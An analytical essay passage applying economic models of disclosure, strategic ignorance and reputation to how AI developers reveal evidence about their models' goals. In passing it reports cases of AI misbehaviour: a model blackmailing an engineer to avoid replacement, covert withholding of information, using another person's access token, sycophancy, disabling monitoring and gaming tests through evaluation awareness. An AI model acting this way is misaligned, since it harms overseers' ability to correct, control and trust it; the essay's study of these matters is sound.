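Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, considered company managers who may have no information to disclose and cannot prove that they have none. A manager with bad news can pretend to know nothing. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this idea and found that only some managers disclose, because investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is ignorant or hiding something. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), this conclusion also holds in later models with other kinds of evidence.

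Suppose again that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, but that each seller has evidence of it only with probability p. Sellers with evidence disclose it if their quality is above some threshold t. Those who stay silent are of two kinds:

- ignorant sellers, who make up a share 1 − p of all sellers and have an average quality of 1/2;
- sellers with bad news, who make up a share pt and have an average quality of t/2.

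Buyers pay silent sellers the average quality of the whole group. A seller exactly at the threshold must do equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so this average must equal t:

t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt].

Multiplying out and rearranging gives

(1 − p)(1/2 − t) = pt²/2.

The left side is what ignorant sellers lose because buyers suspect them of hiding something, and the right side is what sellers with bad news gain by hiding it. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, give a more general form of this equation, which also allows for a cost of disclosure. If s is the square root of 1 − p, the solution is

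t = s/(1 + s).

| Chance that a seller has evidence (p) | Threshold, and price paid to silent sellers (t) | Share of all sellers who stay silent | Share of silent sellers who are hiding bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |

When nearly every seller has evidence, buyers treat silence as a bad sign and pay a silent seller only 0.24. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) explains, for a similar model, that silence is more likely to reflect concealment when the sender is more likely to be informed. If only one seller in ten has evidence, silence barely lowers the price, so a seller who knows that her product is worthless can stay silent and sell it for 0.49, almost the price of an average one.

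Sellers with bad news can therefore benefit from hiding it when buyers find ignorance credible. Each gains more from doing so as ignorance becomes more common, although fewer sellers then have bad news to hide. Concealment is most common when three quarters of sellers have evidence, at which point a quarter of all sellers hide bad news. As a result, ignorant sellers receive less than the 0.5 that their goods are worth on average.

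An AI developer never observes its model's goals, so "quality" here means the estimate its evidence supports. If buyers believe that nobody can find out much about those goals, a developer that has found something alarming can stay silent and pass for one that has found nothing. It gains less from silence when the evidence is weak. Suppose the best possible evidence would raise the estimated quality only to 0.55, and the worst would lower it only to 0.45. At p = 0.5, buyers would then pay silent sellers about 0.49, and the seller with the worst news would gain only 0.04 by hiding it.

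This protection may not last. According to Jung and Kwon, if investors learn bad news from another source, a manager may disclose information he had withheld to show that things are less bad than they fear, which reveals that he had been withholding it. Similarly, a developer that responded to a public incident with a reassuring test result from months earlier would reveal that it had the result all along.

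### When disclosure has costs or benefits of its own

Publishing evidence about a model could reveal trade secrets or help people attack the model. These risks give even developers with fairly favorable evidence a reason to withhold it. In the example with p = 0.5, a disclosure cost of 0.1 raises the disclosure threshold from 0.41 to about 0.52, so more than half of the sellers with evidence withhold it.

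Bertomeu and colleagues treat both reasons for silence as a cost that only the seller knows. A seller with no evidence faces an infinite cost of disclosure, and a seller who would be punished for staying silent faces a negative one. Akerlof's market is a special case of their model, in which keeping the good corresponds to disclosing and selling it at the average price corresponds to staying silent.

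They fitted the model to a sample of managers' earnings forecasts and found many that contained bad news. A simple threshold rule would predict none, because managers with bad news would keep quiet. Their estimates suggest that disclosure costs are high on average but vary a great deal. A developer that publishes something unflattering may therefore still be hiding something worse. Silence is not proof of concealment either, since a silent developer may only have more to lose by publishing.

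### What a system card can disclose

When developers release a major model, they often publish a system card that describes the model's capabilities, the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. Some statements in a system card could provide evidence about the model's goals, while others describe the developer's process. The statements in this table are invented examples.

| Statement | What it reports | What buyers can infer about goals |
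|---|---|---|
| "The model tried to disable its monitoring in 3 of 2,000 staged tests." | Behaviour | Something, if a misaligned model would probably have tried more often |
| "We searched the model's internal activations for hidden aims and found none." | Internal evidence | Something, if the search would probably have found them |
| "Three outside groups tested the model for six weeks." | Process | Little without the results |
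| "We trained the model to admit its mistakes." | Process | Something, if such training improves goals |
| "We know of no evidence that the model has harmful goals." | The developer's knowledge | Little, unless buyers know how hard it looked |
| "The model is aligned." | A conclusion | Nothing without supporting evidence |

How much a test result reveals about a model's alignment depends on how often misaligned models would pass the test. Suppose that 10% of models are misaligned and that 99% of aligned models pass. If only 20% of misaligned models pass, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 2.2%. If 90% of them pass, perhaps because they recognize that they are being tested (evaluation awareness), a pass lowers the chance only to about 9.2%. The developer can report the result accurately in a system card in both cases, but it may not know which case applies.

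Claims such as "the model is aligned" fall outside Grossman's argument, which covers only statements that someone can verify at little cost. He excludes a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, partly because "best" has no clear meaning. To disclose alignment in Grossman's sense, a developer would have to specify what counts as alignment and how an outsider could check for it.

Statements about process are much easier to verify than statements about goals. Buyers know that a developer knows how long it tested a model and whom it hired to help. If it doesn't disclose this, they can reasonably suspect that it did little, so silence about process should unravel as developers that did more say so. Silence about goals can persist because a developer may not know what its model's goals are. The theory therefore predicts that developers will disclose more about their procedures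 than about their models' goals, even though buyers care about the procedures mainly for what they imply about the goals.

A developer can also conceal poor results in a long document by choosing which results to highlight. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's observations, and finds an equilibrium in which he always reports the most favourable ones. A sensible buyer then assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one she has seen. If a developer ran 200 tests and the summary lists its ten best results, readers should assume that the other 190 are no better than the worst of those ten. But they can do so only if they know how many tests the developer ran. If it might have run only ten, they cannot tell a developer with 190 poor results from one with none.

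### Credible signals of benign development

The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage has proposed ways for developers to make their claims believable. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay written before the US election of November 2024, calls a system or organisation benign if it poses no significant danger to third parties. Outsiders should be highly confident that:

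- the developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, enable others to cause one, or let thieves take its technology and cause one;
- its statements about evaluating and reducing risks are complete and accurate;
- its statements about how people use its technology are complete and accurate;
- it does not plan to harm others, and any change of plan would be visible early enough for others to act.

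A developer knows its own plans and what it has left out of its statements, so it could in principle signal or disclose these things even if it knew nothing about its model's goals. Demanding complete statements is especially useful, because a buyer who could verify that they were complete would be in the position of Milgrom's buyer, and a developer with bad test results could no longer pretend to have no results. But avoiding accidents depends partly on the model's goals, so an honest developer may be unable to assure outsiders that it will avoid them, because it isn't confident of this itself.

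Brundage attributes the difficulty of credible signalling to AI being a general-purpose technology, which people can use in both harmful and harmless ways, and to the risk that the information needed to show that a system is benign may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. Neither obstacle involves ignorance on the developer's part, and several of his proposals assume that someone inside the organisation knows the truth. He suggests that neutral auditors could vouch for a claim without publishing the evidence behind it, and that a global system of rewards could encourage whistleblowers to report false claims. Whistleblowers could report a laboratory that deceptively chooses which model to show its auditors, which is one of his examples, but they could not report a harmful goal that nobody has noticed.

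He also draws on arms control, where rival states have inspected one another's weapons facilities without giving up all their secrets. Nuclear inspectors check facts that the inspected state usually knows already, such as what a site contains. The Joint Verification Experiment, another of his precedents, is a better fit for a developer that doesn't know its model's goals, because in it the United States and the Soviet Union tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions at all. A comparable experiment on AI models would test whether a method could detect harmful goals, and both developer and buyer would learn from the result.

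### Do buyers use the information they get?

Disclosure helps only if buyers respond sensibly to it. Erlei and colleagues tested this in their simulated market. They recruited 330 people online to judge whether skin images showed cancer, whether to approve loans, and whether hotel reviews were genuine. Each person made ten decisions per task and earned 30 coins for each correct decision, whether they decided alone or used one of the ten AI systems.

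The researchers set the average accuracy of a good system at 90% and of a lemon at 15%, and they expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. Depending on the condition, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, and participants saw either no information about the systems or an accuracy label. All the good systems had a high-accuracy label, but so did a third of the lemons. Each of these six conditions had 50 participants. Another 30 people faced nine lemons with full information, which let them identify the one good system with certainty.

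Without labels, participants overestimated the number of lemons when lemons were scarce and underestimated it when they were common. They learned little over the 30 decisions, although they found out after each one whether it was correct. Accuracy labels did not significantly change how often people used AI, but they helped people avoid lemons. With three lemons in the pool, labels raised earnings by about 36 coins per task, equivalent to just over one more correct decision in ten. With six lemons the gain was about 24 coins, and with nine it was 8, which was not statistically significant.

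When nine of the ten AI systems were lemons, participants earned about 91 coins more per task with full information than with none. Even so, participants handed only 58% of their decisions to a system they could see was right 90% of the time. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust may explain this. Buyers may therefore undervalue a good AI system even after its developer has proved its quality.

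The researchers in this experiment knew each system's true quality because they set it. They also attached the labels themselves, so no seller had to find out the quality or decide whether to reveal it. Participants got feedback on every decision, whereas customers may never get feedback about a model's goals.

The participants who saw labels also knew how often the labels misled. In the market with six lemons and four good systems, all the good systems and two of the lemons had high-accuracy labels, so a system with that label had a two-thirds chance of being good. If participants had not known how many lemons could earn the label, they could have said only that the chance was between 40% and 100%. Buyers of AI models are in that position when a developer reports that a model passed a test of the model's goals, because nobody knows what share of misaligned models would pass.

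## Will a developer choose to find out?

Sellers decide whether to test their products, so they partly control how much they know about them. A seller who fears bad news can choose not to test, which economists call strategic ignorance. Whether this benefits the seller depends largely on whether she would be allowed to hide the test result.

### The value of a secret test

A product is worth either 100 or 0 to buyers, with equal odds, and neither the seller nor the buyers know which. Untested, it sells for 50. The seller can pay for a perfect test without anyone else knowing. If the product passes, she shows the result and sells it for 100. If it fails, she says nothing and sells it for 50, because buyers assume that silent sellers haven't tested. Before paying for the test, she expects

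½ × 100 + ½ × 50 = 75.

That is 25 more than she would get without the test, so if the test costs less than 25, every seller has a reason to test. Buyers realise that silent sellers may be hiding failures, so the price of silent products falls below 50, which makes testing even more attractive. In the end every seller tests, good products sell for 100 and silent ones are worth nothing.

Sellers now earn an average of 50 minus the cost of the test, less than they earned when nobody tested. They would like to promise not to test, but buyers could not check whether they kept the promise. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) finds the same temptation to test in a more general model, and finds that buyers prefer sellers to gather evidence secretly rather than openly.

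If the test costs between 25 and 50, nobody testing and everybody testing are both possible outcomes. If nobody tests, a product with no disclosed test result sells for 50, and a secret test isn't worth its cost. If everybody tests, a product with no disclosed result is worth nothing, so a seller will pay up to 50 for an even chance of selling at 100. Golding (1982), in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, also found several equilibrium levels of testing when tests are costly. In his model, firms never test too little and may test too much.

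Symmetric ignorance about AI models is unstable if developers can test goals cheaply and keep bad results to themselves. It could last if no such test exists. Whether one exists depends on what developers can learn from weights, training data and logs.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Now suppose the law requires sellers to publish every test result. A product that passes sells for 100 and one that fails sells for nothing, so a tested product brings in 50 on average, the same as an untested one, and no seller will pay for a test. Buyers don't treat a missing result as a sign of failure, because they know that a seller who had tested would have published the result.

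Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, describe a paradox in which a seller will test her product and disclose what she learns unless the law requires disclosure. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to report whatever it found.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives two reasons why firms gain more from testing when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory. A firm that tests can hide bad results, and a firm that doesn't test suffers from the suspicion that it did and is hiding bad results.

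We can separate the two effects by supposing that a test costs less than 35 for 400 of 700 sellers and more than 35 for the other 300. The 400 test, and 200 of them pass and disclose. That leaves 500 silent sellers, 200 with products that failed and 300 with untested products worth 50 on average, so a silent seller's product is worth 30 on average. A seller who tests expects ½ × 100 + ½ × 30 = 65, while one who doesn't test gets 30. The test is worth 35 to her, whereas it would be worth nothing if she had to disclose the result. The chance to hide a failure accounts for 15 of the 35, because it raises her expected price after testing from 50 to 65. Buyers' suspicion accounts for the other 20, because it lowers the price of an untested product from 50 to 30.

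In Polinsky and Shavell's model, some firms test even when they must disclose the result. Customers differ in how much they value the product, so a firm that knows the risk can choose a more profitable price. But the firm gets only part of the benefit of better-informed purchases. If the demand curve is a straight line, the information is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society.

They conclude that either rule can be better for society. Under mandatory disclosure, customers learn everything firms know, but firms know less because they test less. Under voluntary disclosure, firms test more and publish more good news, but they hide bad news. The trade-off would disappear if a government could ensure that firms did the right tests, but regulators usually know too little to do this well. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds,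 but not for anyone heavier.

A duty to disclose also requires a way to catch firms that hide results. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a state can sometimes do this, since it can demand documents and compel testimony under oath. They also assume that a private auditor cannot certify that a firm knows nothing, so an ignorant firm cannot clear itself of suspicion.

### When someone can act on the result

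In the first example, testing changes the price of a product but not what anyone does with it. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, calls what such a test reveals mere foreknowledge and distinguishes it from information that can raise the value of the product. Money spent on mere foreknowledge is wasted from society's point of view, but a seller who can hide bad results has a reason to pay for the test anyway.

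A test has social value if the seller can repair a product that fails. Suppose a repair costs 10 and makes a worthless product worth 60. Testing and repairing then add ½ × (60 − 10) = 25 on average, and a seller who must disclose the result would pay up to that amount for the test. This illustrates Shavell's conclusion that it is desirable to require sellers to disclose, whereas voluntary disclosure gives them too much reason to investigate. Buyers, however, may need to be allowed to keep what they learn private. A buyer who had to reveal that a piece of land was unusually valuable might have to pay its full value, and would then have little reason to investigate it.

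A seller who gets the whole benefit of a repair has the right incentive to test, but an AI developer may get very little of the benefit of discovering harmful goals. In the earlier illustration, a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, in which case it does 2,000 of harm to outsiders. Untested, it sells for up to 85, but its expected harm to outsiders is 200, which leaves an average net loss of 115.

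If a perfect test existed, a developer that had to publish the result would expect to earn 0.9 × 100 = 90, because an aligned model is worth 100 to its buyer and nobody would buy one that failed. That is only 5 more than it would expect to earn without the test. Society would gain 205, because the test would turn an expected loss of 115 into an expected gain of 90.

A developer that could hide a failed test would value testing more. As long as buyers paid 85 for a model with no disclosed result, the developer would expect 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 85 = 98.5 from testing, so it would pay up to 13.5 for the test. If the test cost every developer between 5 and 13.5, all of them would test under voluntary disclosure. Buyers would then infer that any model with no disclosed result had failed, and no misaligned model would sell. Under a duty to disclose, no developer would test, and misaligned models would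 sell along with the others.

This advantage of voluntary disclosure weakens if some developers cannot test their models. Buyers would then still place some value on models sold without test results, so a developer whose model had failed could knowingly sell it by withholding the result.

Liability can change a firm's incentives too. Under negligence law, a firm pays for harm only if it took too little care in making the product. Polinsky and Shavell find that firms then take the required care and pay nothing, so the comparison between voluntary and mandatory disclosure does not change. Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm even if it was careful. Customers who expect full compensation no longer need to know the risk, so the disclosure rule makes no difference. The firm still gains from testing because it can set its price to reflect the harm it expects to pay for.

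The harm in their model falls on customers, but we can extend strict liability to the 2,000 of harm to outsiders. A developer that had to pay for this harm would lose 115 on average by selling an untested AI model, so it would not sell one. With a perfect test it would expect to earn 90, so it would pay up to 90 for the test. This assumes that the developer could afford to pay the 2,000.

### Sellers who already suspect a problem

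Before they test, the sellers in these examples know no more than the buyers. Bar-Gill and Porat drop this assumption in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (2020). In a 2017 draft, they give the example of a homeowner who suspects that underground water threatens her house's foundations and can hire a surveyor to find out.

A duty to disclose test results can be less effective when sellers privately suspect a fault. Suppose that a product shown to be good sells for 100, one shown to be bad sells for 0, and an untested one sells for 50. Sellers must publish any result. A seller who thinks her product has a 70% chance of being good expects to sell it for 70 after a test, so she would pay up to 20 for one. A seller who thinks the chance is 30% expects only 30, so she would refuse even a free test. Sellers are therefore least willing to test when they are most likely to find a fault. As the optimistic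 sellers test, the price of untested products falls, which may push some of the others to test as well.

How much society loses depends on what people can do with the result. Bar-Gill and Porat distinguish improvement, which is worthwhile when the news is good, from remediation, which is worthwhile when the news is bad. The homeowner could put up an office building if the ground is dry, or repair the foundations if it is wet. When the information is useful for remediation, a duty to disclose leads the wrong people to investigate. Owners of sound houses hire surveyors to set their houses apart, while owners of houses that need repair avoid surveyors so that buyers will assume their houses are average.

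Discovering harmful goals in an AI model is useful mainly because the developer can then retrain the model or withhold it. In Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model, sellers investigate more when disclosure is voluntary, but the extra investigation is wasted because they hide bad news from the buyers who could have acted on it. It can be useful when sellers can fix the product before selling it. An AI developer can do this, so it might benefit from a private test even if it never published the result.

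Bar-Gill and Porat also consider a rule that requires sellers to disclose what they know, but only after the contract is signed. Sellers then have more reason to investigate than under a duty to disclose before the sale, and buyers still learn of problems in time to act. The rule suits house sales better than AI subscriptions, because a subscriber who learns of a problem can cancel the next month, and that prospect would give the developer less reason to test.

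Disclosure is also no longer voluntary if a customer asks whether a developer has tested its model and found something bad, and the law requires a truthful answer.

### Why sellers choose easy tests

Sellers also choose which test to run. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies an initially uninformed seller who secretly chooses one of several tests. Any of the tests may fail to produce a usable result, so she can hide bad news as the managers in Dye's model do. Buyers learn which test she chose only if she discloses the result.

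Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth 100 or 0, and its seller discloses only good test results. The seller can choose between two free tests, one that produces a result half the time and another that does so 80% of the time. If buyers correctly expect the first test, they value a product with no disclosed result at about 33, because out of every 100 products, 25 fail and 50 get no result. If they correctly expect the second, they value it at about 17. The seller earns 50 on average in both cases.

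But if buyers expect the first test and the seller secretly runs the second, she has a 40% chance of selling for 100 and otherwise sells for 33, for an average of 60. Buyers would therefore be wrong to expect the first test. The general result, which DeMarzo and colleagues call the minimum principle, is that in equilibrium an uninformed seller chooses the test and disclosure policy that minimize the price buyers will pay when she discloses nothing.

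Under the minimum principle, sellers prefer tests that are more reliable and more informative, but they gain nothing from distinguishing among results they would disclose anyway. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a test produces a result three quarters of the time. If the test measures quality exactly, sellers disclose any result above 33, and products with no disclosed result sell for 33. Those products sell for the same price if the test is instead pass/fail with a pass mark of 33. If the pass/fail test is cheaper or more reliable, sellers will choose it, and buyers will learn from a pass only that the product is not in the bottom third.

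This pass mark is too low to be very informative. In the example, a mark of about 58 would make prices follow quality most closely. DeMarzo and colleagues show that a regulator could make prices more accurate by requiring a higher standard than sellers would choose. They also find that sellers with favorable private information before testing may choose harder tests to distinguish themselves, so a test's difficulty can be a signal of quality.

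The theory predicts that an AI developer will prefer simple tests that most models pass. In the theory, buyers understand how easy the test is and adjust what they pay, but buyers of AI models may be unable to do this.

### Committing to a public test

If buyers could see which test a seller had chosen even when she disclosed nothing, she would earn 50 on average with any test. DeMarzo and colleagues point out that if testing cost anything, she would prefer not to test. According to *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023), Gentzkow and Kamenica showed in 2017 that a duty to disclose does not change the outcome when sellers acquire evidence openly and can fully prove what they know. Sellers then disclose even without a duty, because buyers know they have evidence and would take silence as a bad sign.

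A seller may still benefit from committing to a public test if buyers face a yes-or-no decision. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analyse the case where someone designs a test in advance and cannot hide or change the result.

Suppose half of all AI models are good, and a hospital will buy one at a fixed price only if it is at least 80% sure that the model is good. The hospital never buys without a test, and it buys half the time if the test is perfect. The seller does better with a test that passes every good model and a quarter of the bad ones. Out of 200 models, 100 good ones and 25 bad ones pass, so exactly 80% of the models that pass are good, and the hospital buys 62.5% of the time.

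The seller's commitment prevents her from hiding bad results, but she still chooses an easy test. The hospital gains nothing from this test, because a pass makes the hospital only just willing to buy. Sellers may be more willing to choose hard tests if they can adjust their prices afterwards. *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer* (Gill and Sgroi, 2011) finds that flexible prices increase the benefit of passing a hard public test and reduce the harm from failing one.

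A developer would also have to commit to selling the same model it submitted for testing. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) warns that a company may have a commercial incentive to give evaluators one version and customers another if the features that make a model sell well also make it do worse in an audit.

### Do AI developers avoid looking?

Developers have several reasons to avoid discovering harmful goals, including legal exposure. Bar-Gill and Porat note that American courts ordinarily expect sellers to disclose serious hidden defects they know about, such as termites in a house. If courts applied this rule to AI models, a developer that discovered a harmful goal could have a legal duty to disclose it, which an ignorant developer would not have.

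A bad result shortly before a release could also force a company to choose between delaying the model and selling it with a known problem. Several developers have published safety frameworks that call for stronger safeguards once a model crosses a specified threshold of danger. A company that tests less thoroughly is less likely to discover that its model has crossed one of its own thresholds, although most of these thresholds concern capabilities rather than goals.

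*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) summarises experiments in which people deciding how to divide money used uncertainty as an excuse for selfish choices, while still appearing fair. Psychologists and economists call this moral wiggle room. People also avoid information that would create an obligation to act, and a manager facing a release deadline might do the same without planning to.

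Let q be the chance that a test finds a problem, B the benefit to the developer of being able to fix it, K the cost that comes merely from knowing about it, and c the cost of the test. The developer gains by testing if

q × (B − K) > c.

If K is greater than B, the developer would avoid even a free test.

Developers also have good reasons to look. A model that makes faulty code appear to work is a poor product, so finding out why it does so has commercial value. Developers often run their models inside their own systems, where harmful goals could threaten their security. Worried employees may press for tests, and resign or speak out if managers refuse. These reasons raise B most for problems that would soon affect the developer or its customers. They provide less incentive to look for goals that would mainly harm outsiders or cause harm only years later.

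Little direct evidence shows which reasons prevail. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) claims that developers design evaluations to confirm that a model is ready for release rather than to find as many failures as possible, but it does not measure how often this happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed on internal evaluations, and that much of this information is undisclosed. This looks more like private knowledge, which the theory predicts when disclosure is voluntary, than chosen ignorance.

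However, developers have published unflattering findings about their own models. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described a staged scenario in which the model learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the replacement supposedly shared its values. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as withholding or distorting relevant information, in 13% of their tests. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the model had used another person's access token during internal work instead of asking the user to log in.

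These reports are strong evidence against the idea that developers never look for bad behaviour, because in the first two cases researchers designed tests to provoke it. They also conflict with the simple example in which a seller hides every failure. Developers may publish such findings because doing so does them little harm, as customers may not think that staged blackmail has much to do with their own use of the model. They may also gain from publishing a problem together with a remedy. OpenAI and Apollo reported that additional training had reduced o3's rate of covert actions to 0.4%, though they cautioned that models' awareness of being tested made the improvement harder to interpret. Developers may also value a reputation for candour among researchers, regulators and potential employees.

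The published findings do not show how many other tests developers ran, or which ones they decided against. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. It later acknowledged that, before release, some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour was slightly off and it had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users. Users had already complained publicly, so OpenAI had less to lose by admitting this. A company may fail to test for something because nobody thought it important enough, so the missing test isn't evidence that OpenAI deliberately avoided one. Comparing how much developers tested before and after a disclosure law took effect would provide better evidence of strategic ignorance than counting the bad results they chose to publish.

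## Does reputation discipline a seller that learns no faster than its customers?

A developer that expects to sell models for years has more reason to take care than a one-off seller, because customers will pay less for its next model if the current one behaves badly. Reputation can motivate a seller even when she knows no more about her own quality than her customers do, though people usually make this argument about sellers who know what they are selling and are tempted to cheat.

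### Why an ignorant seller still works hard

Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, a paper he first wrote in 1982, describes a manager whose ability neither he nor his employers know. His output in period t is

y_t = η + a_t + ε_t,

where η is his ability, a_t is his effort, which employers cannot see, and ε_t is luck. Employers pay in advance, so effort cannot raise this year's wage. It can raise later wages, because employers judge his ability by his past output.

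Employers know how hard a manager in his position would choose to work. They subtract that amount from his output and treat the remainder, z_t, as evidence of ability. Let m_t be their current estimate of his ability, h_t its precision (one divided by its variance) and h_ε the precision of a single year's evidence. They then update as follows:

m_{t+1} = (h_t × m_t + h_ε × z_t) / (h_t + h_ε)

h_{t+1} = h_t + h_ε

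Employers' new estimate of the manager's ability is a weighted average of their old one and the latest evidence. If he slacked, his output would be lower than they expected and they would blame low ability. He therefore works hard even though his effort fools nobody, which Holmstrom compares to a rat race.

The manager's output is evidence about his ability because it depends partly on that ability. He doesn't know his ability when he chooses how hard to work, so his effort reveals nothing about it, and this is not signalling in Spence's sense.

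The incentive fades as employers learn the manager's ability. If h_1 and h_ε both equal 1, the first year's evidence gets a weight of 1/2 in the new estimate, the tenth year's gets 1/11 and the hundredth year's gets 1/101. Suppose the manager values each year's pay at 90% of the previous year's. An extra unit of output in his first year then adds about 1.56 to the value of his later wages. In his tenth year it adds 0.53, and in his fiftieth about 0.15. Since the unit is worth 1 to employers, he works too hard at first and too little later, and he has no reason to work once everyone knows his ability.

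In a second version of the model, ability drifts from year to year, so employers never finish learning about it and the incentive lasts. If the yearly drift has the same variance as luck, then in the long run an extra unit of output in any year adds about 0.85 to later wages.

A developer that doesn't know its model's goals could be in a similar position. As long as customers are still forming a view of the model, the developer gains by making it behave well.

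### Good sellers who give up

If a seller doesn't know whether her product is good, bad luck can drive her out of the market even when it is. *Reputation and Survival* (Bar-Isaac, 2003) compares a seller who learns her quality at the same rate as her customers with one who knows it from the start. Each sells one unit at a time, everyone sees whether it succeeds, and good sellers succeed more often than bad ones.

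Suppose that a good seller succeeds 80% of the time and a bad one 20%. A success is worth 1 to a buyer, a failure is worth nothing, and each unit costs 0.5 to make. If λ is the seller's reputation, meaning the chance buyers give to her being good, they will pay 0.8λ + 0.2(1 − λ). By Bayes' rule, her reputation after a success is

0.8λ / [0.8λ + 0.2(1 − λ)],

and after a failure it is

0.2λ / [0.2λ + 0.8(1 − λ)].

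A seller with a reputation of 50% sells her first unit for 0.5. If it fails, her reputation drops to 20% and the price to 0.32, which is less than the unit costs her. If she knows no more than the buyers and values each period's profit at 90% of the previous period's, she will still sell the second unit at a loss, because a success would restore her reputation to 50% and might lead to profitable sales. If the second unit also fails, her reputation drops to about 6% and she quits. In this example she quits whenever her failures outnumber her successes by two, which eventually happens to one good seller in 16.

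A seller who knows she is good expects her record to improve, so she has more to gain from staying than a bad seller does. In the same example, an informed bad seller whose first unit fails quits about two times in three. Buyers therefore think better of any seller who stays, and her reputation recovers to about 42%. The price is then about 0.45, so a good seller loses only 0.05 on the next unit and keeps selling. *Self-Confidence and Survival* (2001), an earlier version of the paper, calls this mechanism self-confidence. Other equilibria exist, but they depend on more arbitrary assumptions about what buyers believe.

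The result extends to partly informed sellers. A seller whose private evidence is encouraging but inconclusive keeps selling for as long as she would if buyers had seen it too. A developer with reassuring logs might convey what it knows by continuing to sell through a period of bad publicity. But this works only if the developer loses money by continuing, which it doesn't while customers pay more than the model costs to run.

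### When the seller learns in private

A seller who starts out as ignorant as her customers may come to know more than they do. Hwang (2015), in *Collapsing Confidence*, studies a seller who gradually and privately learns the quality of her single item while waiting for buyers. His examples include the founder of a start-up and the holder of a complex mortgage security. Buyers arrive at random and see only how long the item has been on sale. They don't know its quality or whether the seller has learned it.

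Early on, buyers assume that the seller is probably ignorant and offer a middling price, which an ignorant seller accepts. Over time, the seller is more likely to have learned whether the item is good or a lemon. The middling offer then becomes riskier for buyers, because a seller who knows her item is a lemon accepts it, while one who knows her item is good waits for a better price. When the seller learns quickly, buyers eventually stop making offers that an ignorant seller would accept and offer only what the owner of a lemon would take. The price and the chance of a sale both drop. Owners of lemons then sell while owners of good items hold out, so the average quality of unsold items improves until buyers offer a high price again.

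The earlier market of 100 cars, half of them lemons, shows why the drop is sudden. Sales at $5,500 were possible only if at least a third of the owners were ignorant. If owners learned one by one, the ignorant share would eventually fall below a third, and the price would drop at once even though no car had changed. Hwang finds no such collapse when learning is slow enough. The seller can even be better off learning slowly, because fast learning prevents too much trade.

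This model describes a one-off sale, but a developer still has its AI after selling access to it. The later recovery is unlikely to occur with AI, because it depends on lemons leaving the market as they sell. The growing suspicion might still arise, because customers could reasonably believe that a developer knew little about its AI's goals on the day of release and much more after a year of studying its logs.

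### What a clean record can show

All these models require a track record that depends on the hidden quality. In Holmstrom's model, ability adds to output. In Bar-Isaac's, good sellers succeed more often than bad ones. If both succeeded equally often, no run of successes or failures would change a seller's reputation.

Because a model's goals are a credence good, its record may lack this property. Suppose customers put the chance that a model is aligned at 90%. An aligned model never fails visibly, and a misaligned one does so with probability q each time someone uses it. After n uses without a visible failure, the chance that the model is aligned is

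0.9 / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)^n].

| Chance that a misaligned model fails visibly in one use (q) | After 100 clean uses | After 1 million | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 96% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 90.001% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 90% | 90.01% | 96% |
| 0 in the situations met so far | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A hundred clean uses are good evidence if q is 0.01, but almost none if q is 0.000001, when it would take a million to provide as much evidence. One customer might never use the model a million times, while the developer's logs could cover far more uses. The developer would then learn faster than any single customer, provided it could recognise failures.

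The bottom row of the table is the hardest case because a model might misbehave only in a situation that has not yet arisen, such as when it controls valuable computer systems and nobody is checking. Until then, its record would be identical to an aligned model's. The other rows have the same problem if the uses are too alike, because a million requests to summarise emails all test much the same behaviour.

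Aligned models also make mistakes, so clean uses and failures both reveal less about a model's goals. Suppose an aligned model fails visibly in 0.5% of uses and a misaligned one in 1%. A hundred clean uses then raise the chance of alignment from 90% to only about 94%, and a single failure raises the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 18%. A customer who hears about an incident has reason to worry, but often can't tell whether bad goals, poor instructions or a faulty set-up caused it.

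### New models, rare disasters and visible behaviour

Developers replace their models often, and a track record describes only the model that produced it. Suppose customers believe the current model is 96% likely to be aligned. Its successor has an even chance of inheriting its goals, and otherwise has a 90% chance of being aligned, like any new model. Customers should then start out believing the successor is 93% likely to be aligned. If the successor had no chance of inheriting the current model's goals, they should start at 90% again.

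Gradual changes in ability keep Holmstrom's manager working, because each year's ability builds on the last and so this year's output affects his later wages. But if his ability were drawn afresh every year, past output would not affect his wage and he would stop trying. A developer's incentive similarly depends on how much customers think successive models have in common, and customers know little about how similar the models' goals are.

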